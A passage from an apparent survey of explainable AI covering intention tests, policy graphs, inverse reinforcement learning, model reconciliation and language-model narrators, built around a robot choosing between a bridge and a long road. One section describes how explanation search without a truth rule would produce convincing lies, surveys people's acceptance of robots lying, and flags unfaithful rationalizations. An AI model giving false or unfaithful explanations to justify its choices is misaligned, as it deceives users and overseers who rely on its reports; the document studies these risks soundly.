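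The test is easier to apply to agents that respond to what is in front of them. In the video game *CoinRun*, designers reward the agent for reaching a coin, which by default is at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, it still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. A full test would have to check every combination of outcomes, which isn't feasible. Strictly speaking, the result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to go right.

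It can also be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. It refused when they guaranteed the outcome by adding that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But perhaps it didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the prompt mentioned C-4, or perhaps it already knew and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

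### How closely the behaviour fits an outcome

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether a car's software was trying to cause a collision. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, approach this by asking how close the agent came to making the event as likely as possible. They need the agent's policy and a model of its environment. A model checker, which is a program that calculates exact probabilities, then works out how likely the agent's policy π is to reach the event from a state s. It also finds the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The *intention quotient* shows where the agent falls between these two limits:

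$$\rho_\pi(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

A quotient of 1 means that the agent made the event as likely as it could, and 0 means that it made the event as unlikely as it could. The denominator is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much influence the agent had over the event. If the scope is very small, the quotient is weak evidence for or against intention.

With the bridge and the long road as the only options, the robot's choice of the long road gives these results:

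| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Robot's probability | Quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet wheels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both quotients are 1, so they don't distinguish the purpose from the side effect. The scope of agency is even larger for the side effect than for the purpose. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5 in their experiments. By that standard, there is evidence that the robot intended to wet its wheels but not enough evidence that it intended to deliver the parcel. If we also allow the robot to stay put, the lowest probability of delivery drops to 0 and the two events score the same. The result therefore depends on the set of policies, just as it depended on the reference set above.

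When the evidence is too weak, the method adds similar scenarios and averages over them. An expert can suggest these, or a program can vary selected features of the original situation. Suppose we move the puddle to the foot of the bridge. The first robot still takes the long road, so its quotient for wet wheels falls to 0, while its quotient for delivery remains 1. For the robot that likes puddles, the bridge is now worth 9 and the long road 5, so it switches to the bridge and its quotient for wet wheels stays at 1. This scenario distinguishes the two robots, but the expert or program has to choose it. Making the bridge more dangerous instead would have left every quotient at 1.

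Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. In the original scenario, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. With 20 extra scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which they counted as evidence of intent. They also compared this car's policy with two others, using 0.75 as the threshold for intent and 0.25 as the threshold for its absence:

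| Policy | Scenarios needed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The measure clearly separates dangerous policies from careful ones, but it may not separate malice from recklessness. A car that was in a hurry and ignored pedestrians might also come close to the highest possible chance of a collision on both dry and slippery roads. To distinguish it from a car that was trying to hit people, we would need a scenario in which the quickest way forward avoids the pedestrian, much as we had to move the puddle.

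In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) recommends the analysis for deciding who is responsible after an autonomous system causes harm. Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2023) are more cautious, claiming that the quotient provides only incomplete evidence of intent because a policy doesn't show what the agent believed. The analysis also requires an accurate model of everything relevant to the accident, which investigators often won't have.

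### Starting from a list of possible desires

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) work only from observations of the agent, without access to its program or rewards. A person first chooses a set of simple facts to describe each state, such as "the agent is holding soup". A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and which states follow. The result is a *policy graph*, a network of states linked by probabilities.

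The person then registers desires that the agent might have. Each desire d consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, the desire to serve soup covers the states in which the agent is holding soup and facing the serving area, and the action is to hand it over. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so, starting from its current state s:

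$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p}P(p)\,P(a_d\mid \text{last state of }p)$$

Here p is any path from s to a state in which the agent could fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. Because some paths can loop forever, the program starts from the states where the agent could fulfil the desire and passes their probabilities back to earlier states, stopping when the amounts become tiny. It attributes an intention to the agent only when the probability reaches a *commitment threshold* that the user sets.

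The graph can then answer three kinds of question:

- **What do you intend to do?** The program lists every desire whose probability is above the threshold.
- **How will you do it?** It follows the most promising next state at each step, or samples several possible paths and reports which succeed. In one state, the agent's plan was to pick up the soup, move right, move down and serve it. The probability of serving the soup rose along the way from 0.82 to 1.
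- **Why this action?** It reports how much the action is expected to raise the probability of fulfilling each desire. If no rise is expected, it reports the chance that the action will help, as with buying a lottery ticket.

The last answer has a weakness when an agent always takes the same action in a state. The probability in that state is already an average over what the agent usually does next, so the action can't be expected to raise it. The fork robot always takes the long road, so its probability of delivery is 1 both before and after the turn, and the program would report no gain. Questions like "why not the bridge?" are even harder to answer, because the graph has little or no information about actions the agent rarely takes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest that solving it would require a causal model.

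The explanations are measured by their interpretability and reliability. *Interpretability* is the proportion of time in which the program can attribute some intention to the agent. *Reliability* is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention that the program has attributed to it. A higher threshold for attributing an intention makes explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

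With a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from an agent in a kitchen where the two cooks had to pass things over a counter. The program could attribute an intention to this agent 77% of the time, and the agent had a 91% probability of fulfilling these intentions. In a simpler kitchen, intentions were also very reliable, but the program could attribute one to the agents that specialised in serving soup only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability, though the program attributed intentions to it less than 0.1% of the time, so neither measure is much use without the other.

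Stretches with no intention can also be informative. During one game, the program could not explain what an agent was doing for about 80 steps. The agent was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate. In another kitchen, an agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires, and its team scored points only because its partner did all the work.

However, "reliability" here means that the predicted event will probably happen, not that the agent acted for the sake of it. If we listed "drive through the puddle" as one of the fork robot's desires, the program would attribute that desire to the robot with a probability of 1 and perfect reliability. The person who lists the desires has to leave out the side effects, so the graph can show that a guess fits the behaviour but not that the guess is right.

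### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A program could search for the rewards that would make the behaviour worthwhile, instead of testing a list of guesses. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell described in 2000. Cano Córdoba and colleagues summarise the method as assuming that the agent is maximising an unknown reward function and looking for the function that best explains what it did. But usually a great many reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

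To see how many, let a delivery be worth D points to the robot, a fall cost F, each step cost c and the puddle be worth p. If the risk of a fall is q, the long road is better than the bridge whenever

$$q\,(D+F)+p>3c$$

A trip along the long road shows only that this inequality holds, or that the two sides are equal and the robot broke the tie that way. With the original rewards and a risk of 0.2, it holds because 4 is more than 3. It also holds if the robot's rewards depend only on puddles. If all four numbers are 0, the routes are equally good, so even a robot with no preferences could have taken the long road.

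Observing the robot in varied situations narrows the choice. Suppose it switches to the bridge when the risk q falls below 0.15, and still switches at that point after we dry up the puddle. Then the puddle must be worth nothing, and D + F must equal 3c/0.15, or 20c. But D and F appear only as a sum, so changing the risk or the length of the routes won't show whether the robot wants deliveries or fears falls.

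To separate the value of a delivery from the penalty for a fall, we need a choice that involves only one of them. We could give the robot the option of staying at home, then lengthen the safe road until it stays. If it will travel ten steps but no further, a delivery is worth 10c to it, where c is the penalty per step, so the penalty for a fall must also be 10c. Only the scale c remains unknown, and it doesn't affect the robot's choices.

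Such experiments are far more informative than extra observations because we choose situations in which the possible explanations lead to different predictions. But the calculation also assumes that the robot knows the risks. If an observer saw the robot with the ten unlucky crossings avoid the bridge, and assumed it knew the true risk of 10%, they would conclude that the penalty for a fall, F, is more than 20 points, since 0.1 × (10 + F) must exceed 3. The real penalty is 10, so the observer would have mistaken the robot's false belief about the risk for a stronger preference to avoid falling.

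The calculation also assumes that the robot chooses the route it values more. Experiments on behaviour alone could not confirm this, because two other robots would behave exactly like the original in every situation we could devise. One has all its rewards reversed, so that it loses 10 points for a delivery and gains 10 for a fall, and it always picks the route with the *lowest* value. The other has no preferences and follows a fixed list of instructions that happens to match the original robot's behaviour.

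Preferring the simplest explanation helps against contrived goals, such as avoiding bridges only on Tuesdays. It doesn't help much against the reversed robot, which is about as simple as the original, since we only changed the signs of the rewards and replaced "highest" with "lowest". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes the general problem. If we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't infer what it wants from simplicity alone, and we have to assume something about how its preferences lead to its actions.

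With an artificial agent, we may be able to check how it chooses actions. An engineer can read in a Q-learning robot's code that it compares the actions' values and takes the highest, which rules out the reversed robot. The code for a trained actor network contains no such comparison. The engineer knows that training favoured actions that earned more reward in the situations the agent met, but not what the network will pursue in new ones. Some researchers therefore look for evidence inside the network.

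## What should be explained when the user expected something else?

A user can know the robot's goal and still find its behaviour strange. Someone who thinks the bridge is perfectly safe will wonder why a robot delivering a parcel takes the long road. Telling them that its goal is to deliver the parcel won't help, because what they misunderstand is the task. *Model reconciliation* explains a plan by correcting the user's model of the task until the plan looks optimal under it.

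Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed the method for automated planning in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). An automated planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions from a written description of the task. The researchers objected that earlier planners explained their plans only in terms of their own task description, which helps only users who already share that description.

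### Two models of the same task

A planner's *model* describes the task's starting situation, goal and available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). The planner finds the lowest-cost plan, π\*, in its model M^R. The user judges that plan by a different model, M^H, and finds it odd if, in M^H, it wouldn't work or a lower-cost plan exists.

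An explanation is a set of corrections to M^H, each of which replaces one item with the planner's version. It is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the corrected model M̂:

$$C(\pi^*,\hat M)=C^*_{\hat M}$$

Here C(π\*, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C\* is the lowest cost of any plan. A complete explanation covers every alternative, so the user doesn't have to name a foil. Each correction must also agree with the planner's model, which prevents made-up corrections.

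Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, so one action is enough. A user who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm before driving. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

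The original method deals with costs and has no chance events, but we can adapt it to the fork by comparing expected returns. Suppose the user has three false beliefs:

| | User's belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping off the bridge | 0 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for a fall | 2.5 | 10 |
| Length of the long road | 4 steps | 5 steps |

In this user's model, the bridge is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the long road 10 − 4 = 6, so the user expects the robot to cross the bridge. Here is how the routes look after various corrections:

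| What the user learns | Bridge | Long road | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | Bridge |
| Risk of slipping | 5.5 | 6 | Long road |
| Risk of slipping, length of the road | 5.5 | 5 | Bridge |
| Risk of slipping, penalty for a fall | 4 | 6 | Long road |
| All three | 4 | 5 | Long road |

### The shortest explanation and the one that lasts

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. At the fork, the only correction needed is that the robot slips on one crossing in five, which lowers the bridge's value to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2.5 − 2 = 5.5. Neither of the other corrections would be enough alone. The penalty for a fall makes no difference to a user who thinks falls never happen, and learning that the road is longer only makes the bridge look better.

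But this explanation stops working if the user later learns the true length of the road, because the bridge then looks better again, by 5.5 to 5. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal whatever other differences the user learns about. If D is the set of all the differences between the two models, the two definitions are:

$$E^{\text{complete}}=\arg\min_{E\subseteq D}|E|\ \text{ such that } \pi^*\text{ is optimal in } M^H+E$$

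$$E^{\text{monotonic}}=\arg\min_{E\subseteq D}|E|\ \text{ such that } \pi^*\text{ is optimal in } M^H+E'\text{ for every } E'\text{ with } E\subseteq E'\subseteq D$$

The monotonic explanation for the fork is "the robot slips on one crossing in five, and a fall loses it 10 points". The bridge is then worth 4 points, less than the long road at either length.

The longer explanation doesn't always contain the shorter one. If Fetch's user later learned that driving also requires a lowered body, they would think the robot had left out a step, since they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the body. The monotonic explanation for Fetch is that driving requires a lowered body and tucking the arm lowers it, but it doesn't include the fact that driving requires a tucked arm. There can also be several monotonic explanations of the same size.

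Chakraborti and colleagues compare these explanations with two simpler ones. The first lists every difference between the models, which is always complete but may be very long. The second corrects only what the user believes about the actions in the plan. This would be a mistake at the fork, because the plan uses only the long road. The user would learn only that this road is a step longer than they thought, which would make the robot's choice look even worse.

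### How a program finds the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and adds corrections one at a time, trying all smaller sets of corrections before larger ones. After each correction, it solves the planning problem again and checks whether π\* is optimal. To save time, it first tries corrections that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user.

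The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the planner's model and puts the user's mistakes back in, looking for the largest set of mistakes that still leaves the plan looking best. If a set makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. At the fork, the bridge still looks worse when the wrong length is put back (4 against 6). It looks better when the wrong penalty is put back (5.5 against 5) or the risk of slipping is removed (8 against 5). After checking only four of the eight possible models, the program can therefore leave the length uncorrected, but it has to explain the penalty and the risk of slipping.

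Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, creating the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In *BlocksWorld*, where a planner stacks blocks, a complete explanation needed two or three of ten corrections, and a monotonic one needed three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, the explanations had to correct four or all five. An explanation can therefore leave out more corrections when fewer of the user's mistakes affect the plan.

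The searches were slow. In BlocksWorld, a complete explanation took between 12 and 127 seconds to find, and a monotonic one between 5 and 18 minutes. For one problem, increasing the number of differences from three to ten raised the time for a complete explanation from 18 seconds to almost two hours. Chakraborti and colleagues also replaced the check for optimality with quicker tests, such as whether the plan works and whether every action in it contributes. This usually produced an explanation of the right size, but for two of the delivery problems it produced three corrections where five were necessary, so those explanations weren't complete.

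### Do people understand the corrections?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a separate empirical study with the same main title, tested the method on people. It was set in a building after a disaster, where a robot inside knows which passages are blocked and a commander outside has an old map.

In one experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The researchers asked 12 people to show that each plan worked and was the best one, and these people usually marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 people had to do the same using as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Both groups agreed more strongly that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many participants added written comments,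 some of which compared the costs of different routes. With only a list of corrections, the user would have to work out that comparison.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and had to judge whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also skip a map. Those who asked for an explanation of the robot's best plan received a minimally complete explanation, all the differences, or only the differences about the actions in the plan.

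Most participants who asked for an explanation answered correctly, whichever kind they got. But after a complete explanation the correct answer was always "the best one", so anyone who simply trusted the robot would also have done well. Stronger evidence comes from the maps where the corrections about the plan's own actions proved only that the plan would work. There, participants mostly recognised that they couldn't conclude more. Because participants chose whether to ask, the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations improved their judgement. The researchers did not test monotonic explanations.

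A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects. In this study, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that already looked best on the commander's map had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these last plans about a third of the time, perhaps because working out the best route themselves took effort.

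Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that explanations can be shorter after the robot has acted, because people learn from what they see. If the robot has driven down a corridor, the commander knows that it wasn't blocked. At the fork, however, a user who watches the robot take the long road can count the five steps, and knowing that number would make the shorter explanation fail.

### When nobody knows what the user believes

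The search algorithms need the user's model as input, and real users don't supply one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) reviews several ways around this problem. One is to list the models the user might have and find an explanation that works for all of them. Suppose a second user knows that the robot slips and how long the road is, but thinks the penalty for a fall is only 2.5 points. This user needs to hear about the penalty, while the first needs to hear about the risk. An explanation for both has to include both facts, so each user hears one they didn't need.

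Another way is to infer the user's beliefs from their question. "Why not the bridge?" suggests that the bridge looks better to them. That rules out some models but doesn't show whether they are wrong about the risk or the penalty.

The user may also have a correct model but reason from it incorrectly. Someone who knows all the facts about the fork but has multiplied wrongly needs help with the calculation rather than another fact. Chakraborti and colleagues call this help *inference reconciliation*. The original method leaves it out by assuming that the user can plan as well as the program.

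### Explaining by restricting the model

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that lets the user explore the planner's model, so it doesn't have to guess the user's. When the user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, the program turns the alternative into a constraint φ and adds it to the planner's model Π. Any plan for the restricted model, written Π × φ, must also be a plan for the original model and must satisfy φ. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the resulting plan with the original. The user can then add, remove or combine constraints until satisfied with the explanation.

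To find out which questions such a program would have to answer, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. Roughly 90% were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action. Another 35 were about why it used one action rather than another in a particular situation. The program can turn each of these types into a constraint.

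If the user of the fork robot asks "why not the bridge?", the constraint is that the robot must cross it. Under that constraint, the best plan is worth 4 instead of 5. This method resembles the foil policies of van der Waa and colleagues, except that a planner solves the restricted problem from scratch. The user learns that the bridge is worse, but a user who had valued it at 8 still has to find out which of their beliefs was wrong. The method is therefore most useful when the user roughly shares the planner's model and wants to explore alternatives.

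It also doesn't assume that the planner was right. A planner may fail to find the best plan, and a constraint from an experienced user can lead it to a better one. The user may also decide that their own plan is better than anything the program has produced. In model reconciliation, by contrast, only the user's beliefs change.

### The same search can find a convincing lie

Model reconciliation looks for statements that will make a plan seem right to the user. Only the rule that each statement must agree with the planner's model keeps them true. Without that rule, a program that looked only for short and lasting explanations would explain the long road with the false statement "the bridge is closed" instead of the two true facts in the monotonic explanation. The false statement is shorter, and it would still justify the long road whatever else the user learned about slipping, penalties or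 distances.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people what they thought of such explanations. In their scenario, rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a complicated route, and a teammate with an old map asks why. The true explanation would have to list all the rubble, so it is quicker to falsely claim that a certain door is blocked. Depending on the group, participants judged a person lying to a person, a robot lying to a person, or a person lying to a robot.

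Participants were fairly receptive to the lie, especially when it was told to the robot, in which case about 60% approved. Once they learned that the teammate would find out, they no longer approved, except when the lie was told to a robot. The survey measured whether people find these lies acceptable, not whether they would believe them.

Another question concerned the explanation that the two halves of the building were not connected on the upper part of the map. This was true, but the rescuer had not used it in planning. More than half the participants approved of the explanation when one person gave it to another, and only 15% objected. Support was even stronger when a robot gave or received it. The explanation is accurate about the building but not faithful, because it doesn't describe what produced the choice. People seem to mind such an explanation much less than a false one, so their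 approval is a poor guide to faithfulness.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn that programs able to model people's beliefs could also manipulate those people. They doubt whether we want such programs to tell even the white lies that people tell each other.

### From plans to policies

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to reinforcement-learning tasks, where actions have uncertain results and earn rewards. The corrections can concern the probabilities of the results, the rewards, the discount factor or the starting state, so they cover all three of the false beliefs at the fork.

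They also distinguish between explaining a policy and explaining behaviour. To explain a policy, the corrections must make it optimal for the user in every state, including ones the robot will hardly ever reach. To explain a trip the user has just watched, some optimal policy in the corrected model only has to produce such a trip with more than a tiny probability, so a warehouse robot that hasn't slipped doesn't have to explain what it would do after slipping.

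"Model-free" in their title means that the program has no model of the user. (In reinforcement learning, it usually means that the agent has no model of its environment.) Instead, the program learns from other people which messages make the robot's actions less surprising. It shows them random sets of messages and asks which of the robot's steps seem wrong. It then trains a decision tree to predict their answers and picks the set of messages E with the lowest total of

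$$\text{cost}(E)+\alpha\sum_i\big(1-\hat L(\text{step}_i,E)\big)$$

Here L̂ is 1 if the tree predicts that a step will make sense to people who have read the messages, and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the program will add to the explanation to remove one surprise.

In the test, 45 people recruited online watched a warehouse robot with a full battery detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. Sreedharan and colleagues excluded seven participants who had found nothing surprising before any explanation. For the other 38, the tree scored 0.935 on answers it had not been trained on, but a tree that labeled every step unsurprising could also score well if most steps were. A more interesting result is the tree's prediction that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough to explain the detour, because people would infer that the box was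 fragile. The original method would have stated both facts, since it doesn't account for such inferences.

However, when a program learns which messages remove surprise, nothing in that process favors true messages over false ones. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and note how similar the methods for producing useful explanations are to those for producing lies. The designer has to make sure that every available message is true.

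### Changing the environment until the agent does what the user expected

The methods described so far change the user's model until the agent's choice looks right. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, instead start from what the user expected the agent to do, change the agent's environment, and retrain the agent. If it then behaves as expected, the change indicates what the user may have overlooked.

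In the paper's example, a taxi drives to a fuel station although the user expected it to go straight to its passenger. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still goes to the fuel station, so the walls are not the reason. The program then lets the taxi drive without fuel. The retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, which suggests that the user didn't know about the fuel. Other changes, or *transforms*, include ignoring some features of the state and treating an action as if it always had its most likely result. The program looks for the smallest set of transforms that makes the retrained agent act as the user expected.

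In the fork example, each step on the bridge will most likely leave the robot on it. If we make this certain, the bridge is worth 8 and the retrained robot crosses. But removing the penalty for falls also works, because the bridge is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, compared with 5 for the other route. Each explanation changes one thing, and the method doesn't identify which fact the user was missing. It finds a change that would make the robot act as the user expected, which isn't necessarily what the user believes.

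Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments, including games with several agents. The users were simulated planners with incomplete information, so the experiments don't show whether people would understand the results. Training an agent from scratch for every possible set of changes takes a long time, so the fastest version of the search reuses what the agent has already learned and tests similar changes in groups. In one environment, it was more than seven times faster than the full search. With this version, the retrained agent still did what the simulated user expected in 84% of states in the hardest single-agent environment.

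This approach suits learned agents because it runs the agent's own training algorithm instead of assuming a perfect planner. But the result describes a retrained agent, which may differ from the original for reasons other than the transform. The robot that learned from ten unlucky crossings might well cross the bridge if retrained without any changes. Before drawing conclusions from a transform, it would be sensible to retrain the agent a few times in the unchanged environment and check that it still makes the same choice.

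### An observer modelled on the agent

The agent doesn't know the user's model, so in *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) assume that the user reasons with a copy of the agent's own. The copy has the same variables but different probabilities, because the user can't see everything. The agent can then calculate what the user will infer from each action or message and choose the one that brings the user's conclusions closest to the truth.

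They first tried this on a belief-desire-intention robot that had to tell people its plan a few actions at a time. Participants guessed the robot's goal much sooner when it started with the most informative actions than when it listed its actions in order or in reverse. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved part of the goal.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, they treat the policy as the intention. The user has a list of possible policies and tries to work out which one the agent is following. To make this easier, the agent adds a bonus to its Q-values for actions that give its policy away:

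$$Q_{\text{clear}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\beta\log P(\pi_R\mid s,a)$$

Here P(π_R | s, a) is the probability the user would assign to the agent's actual policy π_R after seeing it take action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. At the fork, a robot that avoids falls and a robot that likes puddles both take the long road, so the user can't tell them apart by the turn. With a large enough bonus, the robot that avoids falls would steer around the puddle to show that it doesn't care about puddles. In a test with tunnels of coloured cells, a high bonus raised the policy's recognisability score from 0.30 to 0.51, but lowered the rate of getting through without hitting an obstacle from 99% to 87%.

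The agent can also point out the parts of its surroundings that best identify its policy, instead of changing its behaviour. In the tunnels, it highlighted obstacles and cells of its own colour. These are early results from a few examples, and Persiani and Hellström haven't tested the highlighting on people. The method also relies on the list of policies being right. If engineers trained a policy to seek red cells but it learned to keep to the left, the program would still describe it as the red-seeking policy.

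### When the policy isn't optimal, or is right for another reason

Model reconciliation justifies a choice by showing that it is optimal in a model of the task. For a planner, this justification at least refers to facts that were in the planner's input. A policy learned from rewards may never have had such a model, and its choices may not be optimal.

The robot from the earlier example fell in three of its ten training crossings, although the true risk is 10%. The bridge is really worth 6 and the long road 5, so the robot is wrong to take the road. But correcting only two of the user's three false beliefs can make this mistake look justified. If we tell the user that the robot slips on one crossing in ten and loses 10 points for a fall, they will value the bridge at 6. They still think the road takes 4 steps, so they value it at 6 too, and a tie counts as optimal. Once they learn the road's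 true length, the robot's choice no longer looks optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the plan to be optimal in the planner's own model. With a learned policy, someone has to check this before explaining the action.

We could instead reconcile the user's model with what the robot expects. The explanation would then be that the robot expects to fall on three crossings in ten. This correctly describes the robot but not the bridge, so a good explanation would also give the true risk to keep the user from confusing the two. To explain what the robot expects, we would need a record of its expectations, such as a belief map.

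A complete explanation of a policy requires every choice to be optimal, but a large network that controls a robot in thousands of situations will probably choose a slightly worse action in some of them. True corrections that cover all the differences then couldn't justify the whole policy. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest accepting plans that are close to optimal, to allow for users who can't calculate the best one. The same tolerance could allow for small errors by the agent, but someone would have to decide how large an error still needs an explanation.

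The facts that justify an optimal choice may have played no part in producing it. A robot that had only learned to follow wet ground would also take the long road. The monotonic explanation would still be true and would satisfy the user who held the three false beliefs, but it would not explain why this robot crossed the bridge once the puddle had moved there.

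## Can a language model say what an agent is trying to do?

Most methods for explaining an agent produce numbers, filled-in templates or lists of corrections. A language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, can turn this material into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. Sometimes it describes the policy of another agent, such as the fork robot, and sometimes it is itself the agent and explains its own choices. In both cases the explanations will probably sound sensible, so we need another way to check whether they are true.

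### Sounding like a human player

People often can't tell exactly why they did something, and when someone asks, they come up with a plausible reason on the spot. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that machines do the same. Their program produces the explanation a person would have given for the agent's action. They acknowledged that this explanation need not reflect how the agent really decides, but it is fast and requires no technical knowledge from the user.

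One study tested this on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and across logs. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, and the researchers turned their remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network to translate the situation before and after a move into such a sentence. In situations it had not seen, the network produced the right type of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common type would have been right at most 20% of the time. A sentence counted as right if it matched the grammar, so the test compared the network's output with what players say, not with what an agent computes.

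In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task identically. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its next action, and one displayed numerical values. People were significantly more satisfied with the robot that gave rationalizations, and one participant felt able to get into its mind. But the rationalizations reflected, at best, how a typical *Frogger* player thinks, rather than how the robot chose its actions.

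*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grammar with over 2,000 explanations from 60 players. The game paused after each move so that players could say why they had made it. The researchers trained two versions of the program. One took as input only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which they had found to be enough for a Q-learning agent to play well. The other took the whole board, so its explanations could mention things outside such an agent's view.

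Of the 65 people who compared the two versions, 48 had more confidence in an agent with the whole-board explanations and 15 preferred the other version. Participants answered similarly when asked which style they would want from a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected. They liked the longer explanations for seeming to show planning and awareness of the whole situation, but a Q-learning agent with the small window would have had no such awareness.

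Another 128 people rated the program's explanations above randomly chosen ones and below the best human ones. One question was whether the explanation helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. However, the moves in the videos came from human players, and the program wrote its explanations afterwards. The ratings show that the explanations were plausible, but they can't show that they were faithful, because there was no agent's policy for them to describe.

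The program's input would also be a problem at the fork, because it includes the state and the action but none of the agent's values. The robot that avoids falls and the robot that likes puddles both take the long road from the same place, so the program would have to give both the same explanation. It would probably mention the dangerous bridge, because that is what a person would think of.

### Giving the narrator the agent's own numbers

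A narrator can do better if it receives data from the agent. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* tries this with a robot arm that has a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The arm has to pick up cubes rather than bowls and earns more for colours near the purple end of the rainbow. The researchers gave ChatGPT a description of the task, an explanation of what the values mean, and the values for three points at which the arm could act. In one example, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

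| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Difference | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

When asked why the arm preferred the blue cube, ChatGPT replied that the blue cube's advantage in colour outweighed the red cube's advantage in shape. This is a correct reading of the table, and the user can check it. But both objects are cubes, so an attentive user will ask why the red one has a higher value for shape. The arm's network may predict a better grip at that point, or it may be inaccurate. The table doesn't contain the answer, and nothing in this set-up prevents the language model from making one up.

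The robot made the best available choice about 91% of the time in this task, but the researchers didn't test the explanations for accuracy or with users. They note that the explanations depend heavily on how well the agent has learned. An explanation that accurately reports the agent's learned values will also repeat any errors in them.

### Checking each claim against the agent

If a sentence about an agent implies something about its behaviour, we can run the agent and check whether it behaves that way. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a program that makes this check before the user sees the explanation. They tested it in *Crafter*, an open-world game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one collects as many items as it can, and one avoids attacking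 monsters. Two of these policies may take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain why each one took it.

The program starts by collecting information about the policy with several tools. Some of these give only rough estimates, such as a score for how much each part of the situation contributed to the action. A language model uses the results to draft an explanation, which the program then checks in four steps:

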